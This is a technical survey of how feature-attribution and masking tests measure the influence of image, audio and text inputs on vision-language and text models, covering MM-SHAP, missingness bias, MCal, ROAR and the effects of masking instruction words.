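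### MM-SHAP and its successors

MM-SHAP applies Shapley values to single text tokens and image patches, then adds up their absolute values within each modality. The text share, T-SHAP, is

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{\text{image}} |\phi_j|},$$

and the image share is the remainder. Parcalabescu and Frank replace text tokens with a mask token and set the pixels of image patches to zero. An input with 40 maskable tokens has about a trillion possible combinations of visible tokens, so they sample $2p+1$ of them for $p$ tokens, or 81 in this case.

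The researchers tested LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF. On 1,500 pictures with matching captions, the text share was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP and between 56.6% and 64.1% for the ALBEF versions. This contradicted the view that vision-language models all lean towards the same modality. The shares also changed with the input. LXMERT's rose from 35.5% to 62.8% when the researchers replaced the captions with random ones.

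The shares often stayed stable when accuracy changed. On a counting test, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6% when the correct captions contained larger numbers and the false ones contained small numbers, which are more common in training data. Its text share barely changed, from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank regard this as evidence that MM-SHAP measures how much a model uses each modality, regardless of whether the model succeeds. The result shows that the score does not simply track accuracy, but it doesn't show whether 47% is the correct figure, since no independent measure exists to check it against.

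These models output a match score or choose from a fixed list of answers. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) extended their method to four models that generate text, each with about 7 billion parameters. Each input token then has a separate Shapley value for each output token. They divided each value by the sum of absolute values for that output token, so that all output tokens count equally, then averaged over the answer and took absolute values of the results.

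On VQA, the text shares were 87% for BakLLaVA, 97% and 89% for two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, and 85% for mPLUG-Owl3. Parcalabescu and Frank used 100 examples per dataset to limit the computation required. The image mattered more when the models explained their answers, and the text share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points. They leave open whether the high text shares come from the models' training and design or from clues in the wording of the tasks.

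For video, Pollard and Wray treated each frame and each word as a player and sampled 5,000 combinations per question. They blacked out frames, replaced words with whitespace and tracked the model's score for the correct option. They also separated the question from the answer options. For the newer models, the options usually had the largest share and the question a small one. This fits their finding that masking the question often reduced accuracy only slightly. A model can sometimes pick the option that best matches the video without seeing the question.

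Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, adapted MM-SHAP to sound. They silenced short segments of the recording and measured how the scores of the original answer's tokens changed. On multiple-choice questions about music, Qwen-Audio had an accuracy of 0.44 and an audio share of 0.23. MU-LLaMA had a higher audio share, 0.50, but an accuracy of only 0.30. Qwen-Audio's audio share rose to 0.73 when its task was to describe the recordings, so a low share on one task does not reliably indicate how the model uses sound in general.

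The low share did not mean that Qwen-Audio ignored the recording. In one clip it correctly identified a bell, and the segments with positive influence on the word "bell" coincided with when the bell rang. The same pattern appeared in the other questions that depended on a single sound, but Morais and Fuentes found only 13 such questions, so the evidence is only suggestive.

### What moves a modality share

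Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative influences from cancelling out, but it changes what the share means. Suppose the image's value of 1.0 in the worked example came from one patch with +1.4 and another with −0.4, while the text's 1.8 came from two words that both made the answer more likely. The image's share is 36% with signed values, but absolute values raise its total to 1.8 and its share to 50%. The second patch made the answer less likely, yet it increases the image's share as much as a patch with +0.4 would.

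The result also depends on when the absolute value is taken. Suppose a patch has an influence of +0.3 on one output token and −0.3 on the next. The 2024 version of MM-SHAP averages these values to zero before taking the absolute value, so the patch contributes nothing. Morais and Fuentes take the absolute value for each output token first, so a segment with the same pattern would contribute 0.6. Both versions are called MM-SHAP, but their shares are not directly comparable.

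Sampling error makes the problem worse. Errors of +0.005 on one patch and −0.005 on another cancel in a signed sum, but both add to a sum of absolute values. With 400 patches that have no real influence and an average absolute error of 0.005, the image's total would grow by 2.0, more than the text's total contribution in the worked example. Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such fluctuations average out over a dataset, which is true of signed values, but adding examples does not remove the upward bias in absolute values.

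This is one reason the number of tokens per modality matters. MM-SHAP divides the picture into about as many patches as there are text tokens, usually 16 patches in the 2022 experiments and 36 in the 2024 ones. The error then inflates both sides by similar amounts, which pulls the share towards 50% instead of towards the modality with more tokens. But this also means that a longer prompt makes the patches smaller. Morais and Fuentes match their audio segments to the text in the same way. With 100 text tokens and a 10-second clip, each segment lasts about 100 milliseconds, which they think may be too short to mean anything to a listener.

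Pollard and Wray leave the numbers of frames and words unequal and report two shares, one based on the total for each modality and the other on the average per frame or word. The results for EgoSchema depend heavily on which share is used.

| Model and number of frames | Video share, by total | Video share, by average |
|---|---|---|
| InternVideo, 10 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| VideoLLaMA3, up to 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

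VideoLLaMA3 uses the video more than InternVideo does by total influence, but less by average influence. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A video of 180 similar frames can matter a great deal as a whole even if no single frame matters much, because each frame's neighbours show nearly the same scene.

The average can also change for reasons that have little to do with the video. As Pollard and Wray increased the number of extra wrong answer options from 5 to 20, the average share of the options fell and those of the video and the question rose. If the model easily rejects the added options, they lower the average influence of an option word almost automatically. Accuracy tests gave mixed support for the idea that the model relied more on the video. With ten more options, masking the video reduced VideoLLaMA3's accuracy more than before on EgoSchema, but less on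 LVBench, a set of questions about very long videos.

Every share also compares two masking operators. In MM-SHAP, the text total reflects the effect of mask tokens, and the image total reflects the effect of black patches. If one operator changes the output more because it is less familiar to the model, its modality gets a larger share even if both operators removed the same amount of information. Morais and Fuentes mention white noise and the average of neighbouring segments as alternatives to silence, and consider the best choice an open problem. A share of 87% text is therefore specific to a task, a pair of operators and a way of dividing the input.

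### Masking whole modalities or searching for regions

VTRACE, the method in *Tracing the Evidence*, avoids some of these problems by masking each modality as a whole. It aims to rank image and text tokens in one list, using the model's internal signals, which tend to favour text. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two earlier methods placed no image patch among their ten most influential tokens.

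Yuan and colleagues correct the balance between image and text scores with three masked runs. They replace the image, the question or both with pad-token embeddings, measure the log-probability of the fixed response and calculate the two Shapley values given above. Then they multiply all image scores by one factor so that the image's share of the total matches its Shapley share. Suppose the internal scores add up to 0.5 for the image and 4.5 for the text. To reach the ratio of 1.0 to 1.8 from the worked example, the method multiplies every image score by 5. The ranking of the image patches stays the same. If either Shapley value is zero or negative, the method leaves the scores unchanged.

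On six sets of visual reasoning questions, the full method ranked tokens better than seven alternatives. The masked runs contributed little to this: without them, the insertion score for the joint ranking fell from 0.610 to 0.602 and the deletion score worsened from 0.187 to 0.200. Removing the part that follows indirect paths through the response lowered the insertion score much more, to 0.470. The calibration used pad tokens to estimate the share, whereas the evaluation blurred image regions. This difference makes the small gain more credible as evidence that the correction helps, though it may also have kept the gain small.

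EAGLE divides the image into 64 irregular regions and ranks them by repeatedly adding the one that most improves the sum of sufficiency and necessity. A full ranking requires 2,080 evaluations, and explaining a word from Qwen2.5-VL 7B took about seven minutes, compared with 25 seconds for a gradient-based method. But EAGLE can also find regions that lead the model to a wrong answer. For example, InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon partly covered by a fork until the head of the fork was removed.

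Chen and colleagues also use the ranking to judge whether a word depends on the picture. They argue that comparing the full image with no image can mislead, because a word's probability may rise and then fall as regions are added. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.32 without the image, then 0.30, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.35 as four regions are added one by one. The full image and no image differ by only 0.03. EAGLE subtracts the lowest of the four values from each and adds up the results, which gives $0 + 0.55 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.90$. A word whose probability stayed at 0.35 throughout would score zero.

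This score detects influence that a two-run comparison misses, but it can never be negative, so random fluctuations also add to it. The search also favours orders that produce large changes. Because the prompt remains visible in every run, a low score shows that the picture made little difference given that prompt. EAGLE then attributes the word, by elimination, to language priors, which are expectations learned from text. VTRACE measures the text's influence by masking it, but needs internal signals to show which part of the picture mattered.

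### How influence depends on what else is hidden

An earlier paper, *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?* (Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott, 2021), measured how removing input from one modality affected predictions in the other, a method called cross-modal input ablation. It tested five models derived from BERT, all trained to fill in missing words in captions and identify missing objects in pictures. The test data were 1,000 photographs, each with five captions whose phrases annotators had linked to objects in the photograph.

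To test how much the models used images to predict words, the researchers masked a phrase such as "girl" and had the models predict it with the full image, with the girl's region removed, or with the whole image removed. They replaced each removed region with the average feature vector over the dataset, to keep the input within its usual range. Removing the whole image worsened the predictions by up to 25%. To test the reverse, they masked an object in the image and removed either the matching phrase or the whole caption. Removing the caption worsened the predictions by only 1 to 10%. The models used images to predict words much more than they used words to predict objects.

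Part of this asymmetry may come from the training targets. An automatic detector supplied the object labels, which the researchers found noisier than expected, and a caption cannot help a model predict a wrong label. The 25% also reflects more than lost visual information, because without the image the models did worse than a text-only BERT trained further on captions. Either they had learned to rely on images for things a text model infers from words, or the average vectors disrupted their predictions.

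Removing only the region of the mentioned object had a surprisingly small effect. The object detector produces overlapping regions, so the girl may still be partly visible in the region for her racket or the court. When Frank and colleagues also removed regions with smaller overlaps, the effect grew. This was because the first test had left information about the object in other regions, not because the object had become more important to the caption.

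The same model can appear to rely more on images or more on text depending on such choices. Another study from 2021 had found that LXMERT relied more on text. Parcalabescu and Frank sided instead with Frank and colleagues, because LXMERT's average text share was 41.9% on their main set of altered captions. But they also measured text shares of 51.5% on VQA and 62.8% on mismatched captions. It is hard to tell from these figures whether LXMERT generally relies more on one modality.

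*NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) describes a newer model suited to a finer version of cross-modal ablation. The model processes text and raw image patches in a single bidirectional transformer. During training, it predicts masked text with the image visible, at varying masking rates. An experimenter can therefore compare its predictions with and without the image at several rates of text masking.

The image should help the model more as more of the caption is masked. In "a girl swings a tennis racket", the words "swings a tennis" make "racket" easy to guess, so the image adds little. If nearly every word is masked, the model has to get the girl, the sport and the racket from the image. The image contains the same information in both cases, but in the second the model can no longer infer much of it from the caption.

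Masking a question can make an image look less influential, because the image is less useful without the question. In the worked example, the image raised the log-probability by 1.2 when the text was visible and by only 0.8 when it was masked. In a captioning test, masking more text can instead make the same image look more influential.

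## When the model reacts to an unfamiliar input

The third premise of a masking test is that the model treats masked inputs like ordinary inputs, but it may not. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) fine-tuned an image classifier to detect tumours in brain scans, and it correctly labelled one complete scan "tumor". When they blacked out regions away from the tumour, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A masking test would count those regions as evidence for the tumour.

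The likely cause is distribution shift, which means that the masked inputs differ from the model's training data. Training fits the model's weights to ordinary scans but doesn't constrain the model's output for a scan covered in black squares. In the cup example, an unfamiliar placeholder could lower the probability of "blue" even when it replaces a word that the model hardly uses.

### Lost information or distribution shift

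Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out that accuracy may drop after masking because the hidden pixels contained information the model needs, or because masked pictures look unlike its training data. We can't tell which from a masked run alone.

A ResNet-50 correctly classified 76.68% of the complete test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its accuracy fell to 0.5%, hardly better than guessing, when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour. New networks trained from scratch on photographs masked in the same way reached 63.53% on masked test photographs. The remaining tenth of the pixels was therefore enough to classify most pictures, so a lack of information cannot explain the fall to 0.5%.

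Distribution shift may not have caused the whole 63-point gap. A new network can learn to use whatever the mask leaves intact, such as broad areas of colour, while the original may have depended on fine texture that the mask destroyed. Part of the gap would then come from losing information that the original network used.

The same ambiguity affects their test on artificial data. They generated examples with 16 features each,

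$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Only four entries of $\mathbf{a}$ differ from zero, so only four features contain $z$. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed the other twelve features first. Accuracy fell quickly. When they refitted the model after each removal, accuracy stayed level until they began to remove the four informative features. They concluded that masking without retraining can make uninformative features look important.

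But the original model used those twelve features to cancel noise. All 16 features share the noise term $\eta$, which is large compared with the signal. A linear model can estimate the noise from the twelve features and subtract it from the four that contain $z$. Replacing the twelve with a constant removes this correction, and the resulting drop in accuracy shows that the model relied on them. The refitted model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, so retraining showed only that the task can be solved without the other twelve.

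### What the change means for one trained model

Hase and colleagues share Hooker's concern about unfamiliar inputs but reject the argument for it. They say that for a single trained model, the cause of a drop in confidence is clear, because the experimenter replaced some features and this changed the prediction. Asking what would have happened if the masked input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

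The objection is correct that if replacing "red" halves the probability of "blue", the replacement caused the fall. But the replacement both removes a word and puts a placeholder in its position, and the fall alone doesn't show which of these changes mattered. An experimenter can investigate that without a second model by trying other masking operators on the same one.

Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an influence score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence. But when an input is unlike the training data, the output depends more on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its design and training settings. Two copies of a model trained with different seeds could therefore agree on every ordinary question about cups and still produce different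 scores for "red". Hase and colleagues call such scores socially misaligned, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for explanations that convey something other than what people expect.

The argument is plausible because neural networks vary with the seed even on familiar inputs, but the researchers did not directly measure how much influence scores depend on the seed or the prior. Anyone with several trained copies of a model could check this by repeating the masking test on each, but developers of large multimodal models usually release only one.

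### Removing words from BERT and RoBERTa

Hase and colleagues measured how strongly models react to different ways of removing the same words. They used BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, on two classification tasks. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it decides whether a passage from a film review is positive or negative. They trained ten copies of each model on each task, each with a different random seed.

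The researchers then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random using five operators: applying an attention mask, substituting a mask token, deleting the tokens, substituting a zero vector, and averaging the model's predictions over words that another language model predicted as likely in the gaps. Each operator removed the same tokens, so they attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the operators made the input. The attention mask and the mask token did best. The table shows the largest lead that the better of these two had over the third-best operator.

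| Model and task | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.72 |

For BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero vectors than with mask tokens. Surprisingly, averaging over likely words often gave accuracy more than 10 points below that of the best masking operator, even though this method is meant to keep the input natural.

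That last comparison was uneven, though. For the other operators, the researchers took the majority prediction from ten random masks per text. Averaging over likely words was so slow that they used only one mask, so it did not benefit from a majority vote. Deletion also has a problem unrelated to unfamiliarity, since closing the gaps removes information about where the remaining words stood.

Hase and colleagues then made masked inputs familiar to the model through what they call counterfactual training. Each training batch contains every text twice, once complete and once with only 5 to 50% of its tokens, under the same correct label. They trained ten more copies of BERT this way on SNLI for each operator except averaging. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between operators almost disappeared, though accuracy was still 2.23 points higher with the attention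 mask than with the zero vector when 80% of the tokens were missing. Across six datasets, the extra training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of about 0.7 points.

Training on masked texts also changed the influence scores. In a second experiment on the six datasets, the researchers searched for the tokens whose removal most reduced BERT's confidence, and for small sets of tokens that could preserve its confidence when all others were removed. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing the tokens found by random search lowered confidence by 55.8 points in the ordinary models and by 31.6 points in those trained on masked texts. On SNLI, compared with the complete text, the small sets found by random search made the ordinary models slightly more confident, by 1.5 points on average, while the best sets made the models trained on masked texts 15.4 points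 less confident.

Hase and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence is easier to push to an extreme when the input is unfamiliar. Any method that searches for influential tokens may therefore find combinations that provoke an odd reaction. In nine of ten comparisons, the tokens chosen by random search preserved confidence better than those chosen by LIME, a widely used explanation method. Only the researchers' own method consistently beat random search. It starts from a random set of kept tokens, repeatedly swaps a kept token for a hidden one, and retains the swap if the score improves.

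Training may lower the scores by changing how the model uses the text, as well as by making gaps more familiar. A model that has often had to classify texts from a few words may learn to use more of the available clues, so losing any one of them matters less.

All these models were text classifiers that chose from two or three labels. The results show that the operator can change a model's accuracy by several points, but those figures do not apply to a model that generates text about a picture. In the second experiment, four datasets combined a passage with a question or claim, which the researchers never masked because it tells the model how to process the passage. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about masking instruction tokens.

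### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues introduced the term missingness bias for systematic errors caused by how an experimenter represents missing content. The flatworm that ResNet-50 mistook for a crossword puzzle is one example. When the researchers blacked out a random half of each ImageNet photograph, the network's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". When they instead dropped the corresponding tokens from a vision transformer's input, its predictions stayed spread across the classes.

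ResNet-50 also changed its predictions quickly when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first, so the loss of important content is an unlikely explanation. Once a quarter of the picture was black, the model's new labels had little to do with its original ones. The researchers judged this by how close the labels were in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

Missingness bias can make influence scores almost meaningless. LIME runs a model on many masked versions of an input and fits a simple formula that gives each region a score. Jain and colleagues applied LIME to ResNet-50 with eight different mask colours and compared the highest-scoring regions for each pair of colours. The regions overlapped little more than randomly chosen ones would.

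They then tested whether LIME's top regions mattered by removing them and counting how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, they blacked out four sets of regions in turn: LIME's regions for that network, for a second copy trained from another seed, and for a vision transformer, and a random selection. All four changed the prediction at roughly the same rate, because the black squares had such a large effect that their location hardly mattered. When they dropped tokens from the vision transformer instead, its own LIME regions had the largest effect, followed by those of its second copy.

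Retraining ResNet-50 on pictures with half the patches missing largely solved the problem. Removing the regions LIME had picked for that model then changed its predictions more than removing the others did. The same training made little difference to the vision transformer, which already coped well with dropped tokens. This is encouraging for tests that drop image tokens, but the experiments did not include a language model, which processes the remaining tokens in a multimodal model.

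### Correcting the outputs

Retraining is impractical for most people who want to test a large model. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that requires less compute. It leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its outputs on masked inputs.

They measure missingness bias, as Jain and colleagues did, by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and complete inputs:

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\text{class frequencies, masked} \,\|\, \text{class frequencies, complete}\big).$$

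Suppose a classifier labels half of the complete scans "healthy" but 90% of the masked ones. The bias is then $0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$.

Some of this shift could be justified, because "healthy" is a sensible answer if a mask covers the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues partly addressed this by leaving the central patches visible, since tumours are most likely to be there, and found that the skew persisted. The measure can also miss errors, because a model that wrongly changed as many scans from "tumor" to "healthy" as the other way round would have a bias of zero.

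MCal works on the logits, the raw scores that a model produces before converting them into probabilities. It replaces the list of logits $z$ for a masked input with

$$R(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is a table of weights and $b$ a list of constants. To find $W$ and $b$, the researchers run the model on complete and masked versions of many inputs, then adjust the values until the corrected output on each masked input predicts the class that the model chose for the complete one. The fitting problem is convex, which means that it has no false optimum in which the procedure could get stuck. Because the bias grows with the amount of masking, they recommend a separate correction for each masking rate.

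Invented numbers illustrate the simplest case. Suppose a complete scan gives "tumor" a lead of 1.5 over "healthy" in logits, and black squares lower that lead by 2 wherever they are. Masking an irrelevant corner reduces the lead to −0.5, so the label changes. Masking the tumour lowers the lead by a further 2.5, to −3. If MCal adds 2 to the lead, it becomes 1.5 with the corner masked and −1 with the tumour masked. The corner no longer appears to matter, while the difference between the two regions is still 2.5.

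Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three image datasets with a vision transformer, two sets of exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tabular datasets with a decision-tree model. They masked the images with black patches and replaced words in the questions with "UNKWORDS". They compared MCal with several alternatives, including fine-tuning on masked inputs. Fine-tuning left a bias of 0.00067 on the brain scans but 0.17 on MedQA, one of the sets of exam questions. MCal often matched or beat fine-tuning, and did not reduce accuracy on complete inputs. On the brain scans, the regions that LIME and SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) selected for the corrected model preserved more of its confidence.

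The comparison with fine-tuning favoured MCal in that it had a separate correction for each masking rate, whereas the fine-tuned models had trained with each feature masked half the time. With a single correction for all rates, MCal usually did worse than fine-tuning. The researchers suspect that the separate corrections explain MCal's advantage.

MCal is difficult to apply to free text. For $m$ possible outputs it has $m^2 + m$ adjustable numbers, which is 20 for a question with four options and about 22.5 billion for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting in such cases and suggest a simpler $W$ that rescales each logit separately. MCal also needs access to logits, which some commercial models do not provide. None of the tests combined images with text.

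A more basic limit is that MCal's correction depends only on the model's output and the masking rate, so two masked inputs with the same logits and rate get the same correction, whichever parts are missing. MCal can therefore remove an average reaction to black squares or "UNKWORDS", but not a reaction that occurs only when the placeholder replaces a particular word. If a placeholder after "is not" disrupts the model's output more than one at the start of the instruction, that difference remains in the scores.

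### Retraining and the changed model

Hooker and colleagues turned their argument for retraining into ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test of explanation methods. An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test picture. The researchers replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, and measure their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy suggests that the method was better at identifying important pixels. They made 540 altered datasets and repeated the training five times on each.

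After retraining, three common methods that calculate pixel importance from gradients did no better than a random ranking, and often worse, although they had seemed to work without retraining. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the results of many slightly altered pictures, did much better than random.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests retrained networks rather than the one the explanation describes. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. They also acknowledge that steady accuracy is harder to interpret, because other pixels may contain the same information. For example, given the prompt "Name the cup that is not red. Do not name the red cup", a model retrained without the first "red" could answer using the second. Accuracy would then not fall,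 even if the original model had used only the first.

Fine-tuning on masked inputs takes less compute than training from scratch because it starts from the trained model. F-Fidelity, an evaluation framework by Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025), takes this approach. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju use a more selective form in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023). In their example, a classifier tells cows from camels using only the animal's hump and the sand. Painting the sky a uniform colour may still change its prediction, because the picture now looks strange. Their method alternates between identifying such irrelevant regions and training the model to ignore their removal, while a second training objective keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

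A fine-tuned model can make similar predictions to the original while using different evidence. Both can answer "blue" from the complete cup picture, one because of the words "not red" and the other because of a bias toward blue cups. Objections to studying a changed model therefore apply to fine-tuning too, though probably less strongly than to training from scratch. They do not apply if the model that people use has itself had this training, as Hase and colleagues recommend, but someone testing a finished multimodal model rarely has that option.

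### Why blurred maps score better

ROAR can also give explanations high scores for the wrong reason. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found early evidence of this. Its method scored slightly below two others on ROAR, and the researchers suspected that those methods had an advantage because their importance maps were smoother. When the researchers smoothed their own maps, the gap closed.

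Song, Cha and Seo (2026) tested the effect on three image datasets in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They applied two filters to finished importance maps: a Gaussian blur and a filter that replaces each value with the largest value nearby. Neither filter uses the picture or the model, so neither can add information about what the model does. Yet the blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the other filter improved it in 74. The results were similar for ROAD, a variant designed to correct other weaknesses of ROAR.

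The shape of the mask explains much of this. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so a network can often infer a missing pixel from those around it. Masking with a blurred importance map removes connected areas, which leaves no nearby pixels to infer them from. Song and colleagues showed the effect without an importance map by removing half of each picture in a dataset of bird species and retraining the network. Accuracy was 71% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% when they formed one random rectangle.

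They also constructed a small example in which a map becomes useless as an explanation but gets a better score. An input has two independent features, and the label always equals the first. The model sometimes uses the first feature and sometimes the second, and the original map ranks the one it uses highest. A processing step replaces this map with one that always ranks the first feature highest. The new map contains no information about the model, but it scores better because ROAR now always removes the feature that determines the label, so the retrained model can only guess.

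This casts some doubt on the original ROAR rankings. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels, so part of the advantage may come from the shape of the masks. The evidence is limited because some of the 81 differences were small and Song and colleagues tested only image classifiers. But shape matters for masking tests in general, since hiding 50 adjacent image tokens can remove more information than hiding 50 scattered ones. A fair comparison with random masks has to match the shape as well as the number of tokens.

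### When the output is generated text

A separate objection concerns models that write their answers. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) presents a method that highlights the image regions related to each generated word. Its supplement argues that masking tests are invalid for evaluating such methods on multimodal language models. A classifier's classes are fixed, so an experimenter can track its confidence in one of them. But masking part of a multimodal model's input may lead it to write a different sentence, in which the word under study is missing or has a different context.

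The problem arises when the model writes a new answer after each masking. Teacher forcing avoids it by keeping the original answer fixed. The experimenter can then measure the probability of "blue" after masking, even if the model would now write "red". EAGLE and VTRACE both evaluate their explanations this way. The supplement does not discuss teacher forcing, and it gives no figures to support its claim that masking drastically changes the generated text.

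A weaker form of the objection still applies, because fixing the answer can also create an unfamiliar input. Suppose the experimenter masks the whole cup picture, and the model would now begin its answer with "I can't see any cups". Teacher forcing instead makes it continue from "The cups are red and", which it would have been unlikely to write. The probabilities of the later words are then measured in a situation that would rarely arise in normal use. The first few answer tokens are less affected because fewer forced words come before them.

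The supplement also calls the amount of computation unacceptable, because the number of runs is the number of answer tokens multiplied by the number of masking levels. That is true for a method that produces a separate map for every word and tests each map at several levels, but testing one instruction word takes only a single masked run, which gives the probabilities of all the tokens in the fixed answer.

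Instead of masking, the researchers measure how well the region highlighted for a noun overlaps the object it names, and whether words such as "the" and "with" highlight little of the image. This shows whether the highlighting looks plausible to a person. If a model writes "racket" because it follows "swings a tennis", highlighting the racket would score well even though the model did not need that part of the image.

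## When masking instruction words changes what is asked

The second premise of a masking test is that hiding part of the input doesn't change the task. This holds when part of a picture is hidden, because the question stays the same. But instruction tokens tell the model what to do, so hiding one can change the meaning of the instruction or make it unclear. The model may then give a different answer because it has correctly followed the new instruction.

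### What can happen to a request

Deleting words from "Name the cup that is not red" can have four outcomes.

| Words deleted | What remains | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | Name cup that is not red | The request survives |
| "red" | Name the cup that is not | The request becomes vague |
| "not" | Name the cup that is red | It becomes a different, fluent request |
| "Name", "cup", "red" | the that is not | It stops being a request |

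The premise holds if masking leaves the request intact or makes it vague, since only a detail is missing. It fails if masking removes "not", because the correct answer becomes "red" and a good model should give "blue" a probability near zero. It also fails if only "the that is not" remains, because those words don't state a task. The model might then describe the picture or ask what the user wants, so the probability of "blue" depends on how the model usually responds to a picture without an instruction.

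The effect of masking a word also depends on how it is masked. Deleting "not" from "Name the cup that is not red" reverses the request. Replacing it with a visible placeholder gives "Name the cup that is … red", which is vague because the gap could stand for "not", "mostly" or "bright". Two experimenters using these different methods could both report the influence of "not", even though they measured the model's response to different requests.

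### Meaning change without distribution shift, and the reverse

Deleting "not" from "Name the cup that is not red" leaves an ordinary sentence that could easily have appeared in the model's training data. If the answer changes, distribution shift is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Navigation models, for example, follow written directions through photographs of a building, and a run succeeds if it ends within 3 metres of the goal. Hahn, Raj and Rehg (2023), in *Which way is 'right'?*, swapped "left" and "right" throughout the directions. The new directions were as fluent as the old ones but described a different route. The success rate of Recurrent-VLN-BERT, which chooses one step at a time, fell from 62.8% to 46.7%. Masking the same words lowered it only to 54.7%, because the model could fall back on other clues instead of being misled by a wrong direction.

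Two other models, VLN-BERT and AirBert, compare complete candidate paths with the directions and pick the best match. Swapping "left" and "right" barely changed their scores, which went from 55.9% to 56.1% for VLN-BERT and from 66.5% to 66.0% for AirBert. Changing the meaning of the directions therefore affects the score only if the model uses the changed words.

An experimenter can just as easily create a distribution shift without changing the meaning, by inserting a placeholder before "Name" and hiding nothing. All seven words remain, so if "blue" becomes less likely, the cause is the placeholder or the shift in positions. The whitespace tests by Du and colleagues worked this way, because they left the questions complete.

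Remedies for distribution shift do not fix changes in meaning. Even a model trained on inputs with gaps cannot determine which colour "Name the cup that is not …" excludes. Training on masked inputs can even do harm. If masking turns "Name the cup that is not red" into "Name the cup that is red" and the training data keep the original answer, "blue", the model learns to ignore the difference that "not" makes.

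One precaution is to mask only the tokens that carry content. *MCD* (2026), a method for training a small vision-language model to imitate a larger one, leaves structural tokens unchanged because they form the template the model needs to carry out the prompt. Only candidate tokens, which carry text or image content, can be replaced. The prompt remains a request, but replacing "not" can still reverse the question if "not" counts as content.

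### How often random masking hits a decisive word

Random masking hides tokens at a fixed rate or in a fixed number, regardless of their meaning. A word is decisive here if masking it makes the request vague or changes it into a different one. In the cup instruction, "cup", "not" and "red" are decisive, and "Name", "the", "that" and "is" are not.

If an instruction has $N$ words, $D$ of them decisive, and the experimenter hides $k$ words at random, the probability of hitting at least one decisive word is

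$$P(\text{hit}) = 1 - \binom{N-D}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Of the 21 possible pairs of hidden words, 6 contain only harmless words, so the probability of hiding at least one word that is not harmless is $1 - 6/21$, or 71%.

| Words hidden out of seven | Harmless draws | At least one decisive word hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 7 | 43% |
| 2 | 6 of 21 | 71% |
| 3 | 4 of 35 | 89% |
| 4 | 1 of 35 | 97% |
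| 5 or more | none | 100% |

If each word is instead hidden independently with probability $r$, the formula becomes $1 - (1-r)^D$. At the common rate of 15%, 39% of draws hide at least one of the three decisive words. The probability depends on the number of decisive words, not the length of the instruction. With ten decisive words, it rises to 80%.

Masking each word at a fixed rate also produces draws in which nothing is hidden. At a 15% rate, this happens in 32% of draws for a seven-word instruction. *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports that LXMERT's training, which masks caption words at this rate, left 36% of sentences with no masked token. In a masking test, such draws add zeros to the average change in output because the input is unchanged.

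Averaging over random draws mixes harmless and destructive masks. Suppose the experimenter deletes one word at a time from the cup instruction and gets these invented results.

| Deleted word | Probability of "blue" | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Name", "the", "that" or "is" | 0.88 | 0.02 each |
| "cup" | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| "red" | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| "not" | 0.06 | 2.71 |

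The average drop over the seven words is 0.56, but this doesn't represent the effect of a typical word or of "not". Most deletions cause almost no drop, and deleting "not" accounts for 70% of the total.

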